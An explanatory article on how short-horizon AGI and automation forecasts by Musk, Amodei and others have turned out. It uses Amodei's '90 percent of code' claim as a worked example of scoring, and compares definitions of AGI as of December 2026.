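# Short-horizon forecasts of AGI and white-collar automation: how they have turned out and how to score them

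## What counts as a short-horizon AI forecast

A short-horizon AI forecast is a public prediction that an event in artificial intelligence will happen within about five years. The event is often the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though forecasters' exact definitions differ. It may also be the automation of a large share of office jobs. Company leaders, researchers and commentators make such predictions in interviews, essays and social media posts.

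Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, made a short-horizon forecast on April 8, 2024, in a livestreamed interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Musk expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, marked a nearly identical Musk forecast from 2024 as mostly false, but added that the uneven abilities of current systems make a clear verdict difficult. At Davos in January 2026, Musk thought such a system might exist by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest, according to NDTV's *Will have AI smarter than any human by year end* (2026). As of early December 2026, the earlier date is a few weeks away.

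Even the first deadline depends on which of Musk's statements one uses. In the same conversation with Tangen, he also said that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years", and BusinessLIVE (2024) led with that version. Someone who read only that report would have waited until at least April 2026 to call the forecast a miss, while someone who read only the other would have done so in January.

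A forecast is a claim about the future that could turn out wrong. It names an event and a deadline for it. The annual State of AI Report, which has published 78 predictions since 2018 and grades them after a year, states that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Resolution is the decision on whether the event happened, ideally based on criteria the forecaster set beforehand. The probability is how likely the forecaster thinks the event is.

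In 2024, for instance, the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so Taylor ruled the forecast false, and a solution in 2026 would not change that ruling. The 60% could still have been reasonable, because a person who says 60% expects to be wrong four times in ten. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 60% probability, about 60% of them happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with numerical probabilities, so a forecast like Musk's, which says only "probably", can't be used.

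Some forecasters record their predictions so that they can be scored later. On December 13, 2024, the researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey by the organisation Sage. The questions covered scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI), AI revenue, the risk categories that OpenAI uses for its models, and public concern with AI. The outcomes, which Sage added later, showed that the researcher had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

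Forecasts can be checked only after their deadlines pass, and until recently few deadlines had passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a long-standing tendency to predict AGI in about 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the forecast is made, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. Such forecasts take decades to reach their deadlines. Predicted dates have since moved closer. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026.

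That shift makes 2025 and 2026 the first years in which many AGI forecasts can be checked. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found one correct and one partly correct. Taylor's list of forecasts from 2025 has sixteen more under 2026, eight under 2027 and ten under 2028. The poor score for 2025 is weaker evidence about forecasters in general than it seems, because Taylor picked the predictions for convenience and people who expect dramatic progress are the most likely to make notable near-term predictions.

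### Capability, use and economic effect

Forecasters often fail to distinguish between three claims that each need different evidence: that AI will be able to do a task, that firms will use it for the task, and that employment or output will change as a result.

The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser made a capability claim in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. A test of a single system in a single laboratory could settle it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a claim about use in the same year. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's own AI projects, and checking that requires knowing how Meta's programmers work. A pseudonymous poster, @kimmonismus, made an economic claim in 2025 that Manus, an AI agent, needed six more months to become faster, more reliable and more intelligent,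 and would then replace half of all white-collar jobs. Employment figures settle that claim, and Taylor marked it false. The post predicted job losses from improvements in the product without addressing whether employers would buy it, trust it or reorganise their offices around it.

Sarma and colleagues describe the same distinction as a sequence. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. It is then built into products and working routines, and measurable changes in productivity, labour markets or security come later. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. This delay shows why claims about each stage should be kept separate, but it is a poor guide to how long the delay will be for AI, because software spreads faster than electric motors. Cloud services can deliver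 it almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions, because answers in such surveys are very sensitive to wording.

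### Who makes the forecasts and what they stand to gain

Company leaders see unreleased systems and know their own spending plans, so their forecasts draw on information that outsiders lack. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and means AI that outperforms Nobel winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. But a near date also helps an AI company attract investors, staff and customers.

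The scale of AI investment gives the leaders' forecasts little independent support. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Some people take this as evidence for the forecasts, because firms are unlikely to spend so much on a date they don't believe. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning is circular, since the firms that invest most are often the ones with the boldest forecasts, and the two reinforce each other. A firm may also spend heavily without believing the date, because it would suffer badly if a competitor built the technology first.

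Independent researchers have no product to sell, but for those who study the dangers of AI, their work seems more urgent and easier to fund when the forecast date is nearer. They also tend to know one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that of 65 individual predictions of human-level AI in one collection, 18 came from one close-knit group of futurists and 23 from one person's series of interviews.

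Sceptical commentators often dismiss company forecasts as sales talk, but they too can gain from the positions they take. The programmer Michał Zalewski, quoted in Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, observed that clear and extreme positions build a following, while a person who sees both merit and hype in AI gets few podcast invitations. Over time the position becomes a personal brand that is hard to drop. Luu's example is Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. Luu is a hostile judge of Zitron, though this does not affect the revenue figures. Luu reports owning index funds and some early-stage investments but does not work at an AI company.

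Another sceptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, did better. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. This was the only prediction about 2025 that Taylor marked as simply correct.

Experts who answer surveys have little to gain or lose from any one answer, but they are biased as a group because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to enter it. Knowing how AI systems work is also a different skill from predicting when events will happen, and no expert has a track record of predicting AGI itself.

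Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Their reputations depend on being right, which gives them a strong incentive to be accurate. This incentive works best on questions that resolve soon, since a question about 2070 will resolve too late to give useful feedback. Their skill also may not carry over to AI. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of structured argument. Short-horizon forecasts are a fairer test of superforecasters than distant ones, though the event they are forecasting still has no precedent.

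### Simon, Minsky and the first missed dates

AI forecasts have been missing their dates since almost the founding of the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its pioneers, prepared a talk that Simon delivered and a journal printed the next year. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), they expected extreme changes within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion. That took until 1997, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue of failed and pending forecasts. The talk's broadest claim, that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind, can't be shown to have missed a deadline because its only timeframe was the "visible future".

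Simon's most famous forecast, written for a 1960 essay, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. The deadline was therefore 1980 or, if counted from the book, 1985, and no machine came close by either date.

Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically", then argued that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough terrain, some kinds of open-ended problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, but this doubt seems overdone, because comparative advantage depends on relative ability. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that a person who is better than a colleague at both management and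 secretarial work may still do best to leave the secretarial work to the colleague. People could likewise keep jobs alongside machines that were able to do everything. Simon's claim about what machines would be capable of failed, but his essay also made separate economic predictions about the division of work, which Langlois judges to have held up remarkably well.

The other standard example may not be genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT had told him to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, so by 1978 at the latest. Colleagues reportedly thought 15 years more realistic. Minsky denied the quotation, but the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists it as one of his failed forecasts without mentioning the denial.

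Muehlhauser gathered the evidence. According to one history of the field, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print, and according to another, he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview in a 1997 book, he called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach had invented many quotations or taken them out of context. He also said the team never demonstrated the robot for Darrach, though the article opens with Darrach following it down a corridor. Darrach got the robot's name wrong (it was Shakey) and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

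But Minsky had an obvious motive to disown a forecast that turned out wrong, although he began denying it before it could fail. Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky was also known for being provocative. Before a 1993 interview, one of his former associates begged the journalist John Horgan not to exploit what Horgan, in *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, calls a "penchant for outrageous utterances". Minsky may have said something like the quotation, seriously or not, but it is too doubtful to count against him. His 1967 book is more reliable evidence. In it he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which is a real forecast, but one with a vague deadline well outside the short horizon.

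Other early forecasters moved their dates, much as Musk later did. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. After about 1973 people discussed the subject much less, and the collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

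## Turning a public statement into a question that can be settled

Nobody can score the forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky, because nobody can establish what he said. Recent forecasts usually have the opposite problem: a recording exists, but the words fit several different events. To operationalize a statement is to restate it as an event that observers could agree has or has not happened. The steps, in order, are:

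1. Find the original wording and read what came before and after it.
2. Separate the event, the population it covers, the measure, the deadline and the hedge (a word such as "probably" or "may" that shows how sure the speaker is).
3. Infer a probability if the speaker gave none.
4. Write the resolution criteria, including where the figures will come from.
5. List the other reasonable readings that would change the verdict.

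Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast about computer code needs all five steps. Critics have called it a plain failure and Amodei has called it "absolutely true", and much of the disagreement is about which code to count.

### What Amodei said

Amodei made the forecast on March 10, 2025, in a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

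The two halves of Amodei's statement are hedged differently. "I think we'll be there" is a prediction, while "we may be" expresses only a possibility. The press soon treated them alike. Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" in its article, but the caption under Amodei's photograph had him saying flatly that AI would be writing all code in a year. The article also turned "the code" into "all the code produced", although Amodei had not specified which code he meant.

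Michael Froman, the Council's president, had asked about employment, and Amodei brought up programming as an area of especially fast progress. He then said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as people did those parts, though he expected it to eventually do them too. This context rules out the popular reading that he was predicting 90% of programmers would be out of work by September 2025. But he was answering a question about jobs, so it would also be odd to read his prediction as a count of lines with no economic importance.

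### Separating the parts

The event is that AI *is writing* the code, which is a claim about use, not capability.

Three months ended on June 10, 2025, six months on September 10, and twelve months on March 10, 2026. A fair scorer waits for the later end of a range. The Information ran a column on why the prediction had failed in the week of September 2, 2025. Its writers counted more than six months, but the six months still had several days to run. They had asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which graded the forecast F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but no better industry-wide figure was close to 90%.

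Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. "What we are finding" suggests that he was reporting what Anthropic saw in its own work, while "the world" suggests software in general. His statement could cover all code, professional developers' code, Anthropic's code or the code of particular teams. AI's share also differs by kind of software. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told The Information that AI might well be writing or drafting 90% of front-end code, which produces the part of an app that users see, but much less of the code behind it.

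He didn't name a measure either. The most natural one is the share of merged lines, meaning lines that programmers add to the shared codebase that products run on. A wider measure counts all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Productivity, or how much more work gets done, is a third measure. It is also unclear whether to count code that a person writes with suggestions from AI, which "AI is writing" seems to exclude but many surveys include.

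### Inferring a probability and writing the criteria

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025). Amodei had given no probability, so Greenblatt took the middle of "three to six months" as Amodei's median, the date by which Amodei thought the event had a 50% chance of happening. From this Greenblatt inferred a probability of about 65% that it would happen within six months.

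That figure is lenient. If Amodei meant that the event had a 50% chance of happening between three and six months out, and was equally likely to happen earlier or later, then he was giving it a 75% chance of happening by the end of month six. If he meant an 80% chance for that range, he was giving it 90%. The choice affects how heavily a miss should count, but not whether the forecast came true.

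"May" is even less precise. It could mean 20% or 60%, so a scorer should either record a wide range, marked as the scorer's own guess, or leave the probability blank. The scorer should not take a number from elsewhere in the conversation. Amodei had said a few minutes earlier that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, but that was about models matching Nobel winners within roughly two to four years.

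Greenblatt's criteria covered the kind of code that Anthropic's staff write or might otherwise have written, measured by what they commit to the company's repositories (its shared stores of code). He excluded code that models produce during their own training, synthetic data and probably one-off scripts. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort of code a person might write. If staff used Claude to build dozens of web pages for viewing their experiments, every line counted in Amodei's favour.

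A short version of the question might be: *In the 30 days before September 10, 2025, did AI write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase?* Whoever writes the question should also specify how to treat lines that an ordinary program generates automatically, since neither a person nor an AI model wrote them. The preferred source should be Anthropic's own published count, with the best outside estimate as a provisional substitute. The second half of the forecast needs a threshold for "essentially all", such as 99%. Ideally, someone writes down all these criteria before the deadline. Greenblatt wrote his a month after it, when he already had a view of the answer, but he stated them fully enough for others to apply them and disagree.

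### The verdict in October 2025

By then Amodei had defended the forecast twice. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was so "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several articles quoted "absolutely true" and left out this qualification.

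Redwood Research published a different estimate, in which Greenblatt put AI's share of merged lines at Anthropic at about 50%, and at around 90% on a minority of teams. The company's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if any useful code counted, including scripts that staff ran once, but he thought this was hard to measure and not what most listeners would have understood. He concluded that Amodei's forecast had probably failed, even if charitably read as being about Anthropic alone. He expected it to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. By his own calculation, he had outscored Amodei by a little over one bit, a unit for scoring probabilities.

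The 50% was an estimate based on public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check. Another employee had claimed 90% at a conference, but Anthropic's later figures support Greenblatt.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In February 2026 Amodei gave his fullest account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the forecast "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He also called it "a very weak criterion" and listed much harder ones. AI would write 100% of the code, then do 90% and later 100% of the whole job, including testing features and writing memos, and finally demand for software engineers would fall by 90%. He expected all of these to happen, but said people had mistaken his forecast for the last one.

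The 2025 transcript supports him on that point, but it gives less support to the claim that 90% "happened" at Anthropic, at least by the deadline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of merged code at "more than 80%" as of May 2026. A month earlier, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had put the figure at "90%-plus" on a podcast, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code* (2026). According to a footnote in Anthropic's article, the leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines merged to production.

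It is very unlikely that Claude already wrote 90% of merged lines in September 2025, because the share would then have fallen to 80% by May 2026, while the models improved and staff used them more. Anthropic also disclosed that the share was in the low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A straight line from there to 80% in May 2026 passes through a little over 40% in mid-October 2025. Growth may not have been linear, but Greenblatt's 50% fits these figures far better than "absolutely true" does.

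The same figures also make the forecast look less foolish. Claude was writing almost none of the company's merged code two weeks before Amodei predicted that AI would soon write nearly all of it. He was largely right that AI would come to write much more of the code, but this happened far more slowly than he predicted.

Whether merged lines had reached 90% by May 2026 depends on how the lines are counted. Anthropic considers its figure conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators, not people. If generator-produced lines made up a tenth of the total, excluding them would raise Claude's share from 82% to 91%.

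### OpenAI, Google and the wider industry

The 80% figure for OpenAI is uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) attributes the claim in its title to Greg Brockman, speaking at an investors' conference in the spring. But JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying at the event that in December 2025 coding agents went from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code." By "your" he may have meant programmers in general rather than OpenAI. He also said it was hard to know what share AI was *not* writing, which suggests that the 80% was an impression rather than a measurement.

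Google's figure has a clearer denominator. Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that, as of April 2026, AI generated 75% of all new code at the company, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. He didn't say whether the 75% included code that AI completes while a person types.

Other companies' claims vary widely. Thubron collected figures of about 60% at Airbnb, more than 65% of new code at Snap, around 50% at the trading app Robinhood and 35% at the streaming service Fubo. Chime, a financial technology company, reported a rise from 29% to 84% in four months, but its figures are for code shipped with AI assistance. Microsoft's figure of 20% to 30% dates from April 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that individual staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of their code.

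The best evidence on developers in general is JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professionals between May and July 2026. On average, respondents estimated that agents had written about 47% of their code for work in the previous month, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges.) Only about 22% said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code. That share was 32% to 35% in China, Japan and South Korea, and around 16% in Europe. So almost a year after Amodei's deadline, the average was still well short of 90%, even with assisted code included.

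Other surveys give different figures mostly because they asked different questions. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), respondents to a survey by the software company Sonar said AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their 2025 code, and all of them already used AI at work. In a New Relic survey of 200 American technology managers, 67% put their organisation's share between 51% and 75%, but that included code that AI had heavily reworked. Averaging such numbers would not give a share for the industry. Two attempts to examine code directly produced lower figures. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune, found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* gives 26.9% of production code for the winter of 2025–26.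 The second figure comes second-hand from the online magazine ShiftMag, and both predate much of the growth in 2026.

The average AI share across developers can also be very different from AI's share of all lines. If one programmer writes 100 lines by hand and another has an agent write 1,900, the average of their AI shares is 50%, but AI wrote 95% of the lines. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written three days after Amodei's twelve-month deadline, the technology blogger John Gruber thought it might well be true that AI was generating 90% of new lines, because people were using it to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. His guess is plausible, but it isn't based on a count, and much of that code may never have had a user.

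### Why the share of code is a poor measure of productivity

Greenblatt guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thought this estimate was also somewhat high.

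At other firms, the extra code gets held up in review. The Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that companies that adopted coding agents produced 30% more lines of code but did not complete new features at a significantly different rate, in the statistical sense. The average wait between submitting a change and merging it grew by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. A scorer who took "90 percent of the code" to mean 90% of the value of programmers' work would therefore need evidence other than line counts.

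The leading companies have begun to publish such figures. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "led" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of agents working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Neither figure is a share of code, and both are far below 90%.

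### Charitable and strict readings

The argument for reading a forecast charitably is that scoring should test what the speaker believed. Amodei was talking without notes, said "what we are finding", and knew Anthropic's code better than anyone else's, so he may have meant Anthropic's code. Harsh readings of casual remarks may also discourage company leaders from making checkable predictions. Greenblatt worried that his own article would have this effect and praised Amodei for making the forecast at all.

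One argument against judging the forecast by Anthropic's code alone is that Amodei was speaking to a policy audience about employment, and few people there would have taken "the code" to mean code at one company with a few thousand staff. Greenblatt considered it reasonable to apply the forecast to all professional software engineering, where it does much worse. Charitable scoring also rewards vagueness. With four populations and three measures to choose from, some combination will probably come true eventually, and a speaker can point to that one afterwards. Anthropic also may not be the most favourable population. Firms that build routine web applications might have AI write more of their code than a company doing novel research, although Anthropic's staff had unusually strong reasons to use their own product.

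The strict reading is better as the main entry, because it is what the audience most likely heard, but the charitable one belongs in the record beside it. A scorer should choose both before looking up the results, and should note late arrivals as late, not as successes. For the first half of Amodei's forecast, the record would be:

| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | On September 10, 2025 | Since then |
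|---|---|---|
| Professional developers' code, worldwide (strict) | False | Still false in mid-2026: about 47% on average (JetBrains Research) |
| Merged lines at Anthropic (charitable) | False: about 50% a month later (Redwood Research) | More than 80% in May 2026 (Anthropic); 90% not established |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Uncertain, possibly close | True by May 2026, on the leaders' estimates |
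| Merged lines on some Anthropic teams | Probably true | True by October 2025 |
| All new lines anywhere | No count exists | Possibly true by March 2026 (Daring Fireball) |
| 90% of the work of software engineers | False | No evidence that it has come true |

The second half, "essentially all" by March 10, 2026, came true for some programmers but not for Anthropic or the industry as a whole. Because Amodei said only that it "may" happen, this miss should count for much less than the first.

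His October 2025 statement that the forecast was "absolutely true" needs its own entry. It was a claim about the present that he could have checked, and for Anthropic as a whole it was wrong on the usual measure. This troubled Greenblatt more than the missed date did, because Anthropic had also forecast powerful AI by early 2027 and Greenblatt doubted that the company would promptly admit it if that forecast failed.

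## Which definition of AGI a forecast is judged by

Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by early 2027, Musk has forecast AI smarter than any one human, and AI researchers estimate the date of a third event in surveys. News reports tend to call all three AGI. AI may meet one definition years before another, so whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the definition used to judge it.

### The definitions that forecasters use

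OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A direct test would compare AI working on its own with the people who hold each job on a list of occupations, weighted by wages. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to wages, hours or tasks, or whether physical work counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". It doesn't specify which tasks or which humans, so it is hard to think of an observation that would show whether a system meets it.

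The 2023 survey of AI researchers used two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, so it hasn't arrived if people still do even one task better or more cheaply than machines. Full automation of labour requires machines that can take over every occupation. An older survey used the name HLMI for a much lower bar, machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In one passage, Sarma and colleagues attach this older wording to the 2023 results, although the respondents answered the stricter question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives the 2023 wording correctly.

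Amodei's definition of powerful AI is the most detailed from any company leader. Besides outperforming Nobel winners in most fields, the system would prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and use a computer in every way that a remote worker can, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It doesn't need a body, but it could direct experiments and order materials. Redwood Research turned this description into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to do all or nearly all AI research without human help. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood Research would call Anthropic's forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The first test is the easiest to judge for people who work at AI companies,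 but outsiders might have to wait longer because a company may not release its best system promptly.

Musk's phrase "smarter than any one human" specifies who AI is compared with, but not how to measure "smarter". It could mean that AI beats the best person at every intellectual task, or that AI has more overall ability than any individual while still failing at some things most people can do.

Metaculus went furthest in the other direction and wrote down exact tests. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is the weaker of the site's two main AGI questions, and it requires a single system to do four things:

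- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
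- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question has harder tests, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces. The Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine. The system must also average at least 90% on a wide-ranging set of knowledge questions, do well on a programming test, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Most other definitions don't include a robot requirement like this, because they cover only mental work or leave it unclear whether physical work counts.

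In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. The abilities include reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The tasks are adapted from ones that psychologists use on people, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

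The total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation. It measures abilities that many educated people share, not the specialised knowledge that employers pay for.

### How much the definition moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is the largest measured effect of a definition. Sarma and colleagues explain part of it by treating full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together if respondents considered only capability. Perhaps the word "occupation" made them think of everything a nurse or plumber does, and "task" of something smaller.

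Even when the definition stays the same, wording the question differently moves the answer by ten to fifteen years. The median for HLMI moved about as much between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, when AI was advancing quickly. The median for full automation moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. A scorer comparing two surveys therefore needs to check that the questions matched before concluding that opinion has shifted.

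In the survey with the 2047 median, researchers also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, according to Aguilera Briones. A researcher who held that view and a company leader who expected HLMI by 2027 would both think that date possible, but the researcher would think it less likely.

The gap between the Metaculus questions is smaller. In October 2025 the median date was October 2027 for the weaker question and June 2033 for the stronger one, and by March 2026 the latter median had moved to September 2032. The forecasters were also very uncertain. In October, the middle half of their distribution for the stronger question ran from 2028 to 2045. The same person could consistently give 2027, 2033 and 2047 as dates for "AGI" in answer to different questions.

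### The definitions applied to AI in December 2026

Aguilera Briones used six approaches to defining AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance and failed under three others, including the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. The economic approach could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the sixth approach rules out yes-or-no verdicts on AGI. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, but anyone can repeat the exercise with newer systems.

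The strongest evidence of progress since then comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Astra was also tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives results for two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

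The evidence of weakness is less tidy. The consultancy Forrester observed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures on research work show that AI does not yet do research without people, even inside the leading companies.

| Definition | Verdict in early December 2026 | Reason |
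|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | AI isn't "highly autonomous" across most work, even at AI companies |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | Undecidable | No tasks or comparison group |
| HLMI | Not met | People still do some tasks more cheaply, including ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Full automation of labour | Not met | Covers every occupation, including manual ones |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Not met | Probably past the bar in mathematics, but can't run AI research without people |
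| Musk's "smarter than any one human" | Undecidable | True of some abilities and false of others; Musk gave no measure |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Undecidable | Some conditions are impossible to check |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Not met | No single system has passed every test, including the robot assembly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not met | Requires 100%, and lasting memory is still missing |
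| Forrester's "competent" AGI | Met | Asks only for useful work in one domain under close supervision |

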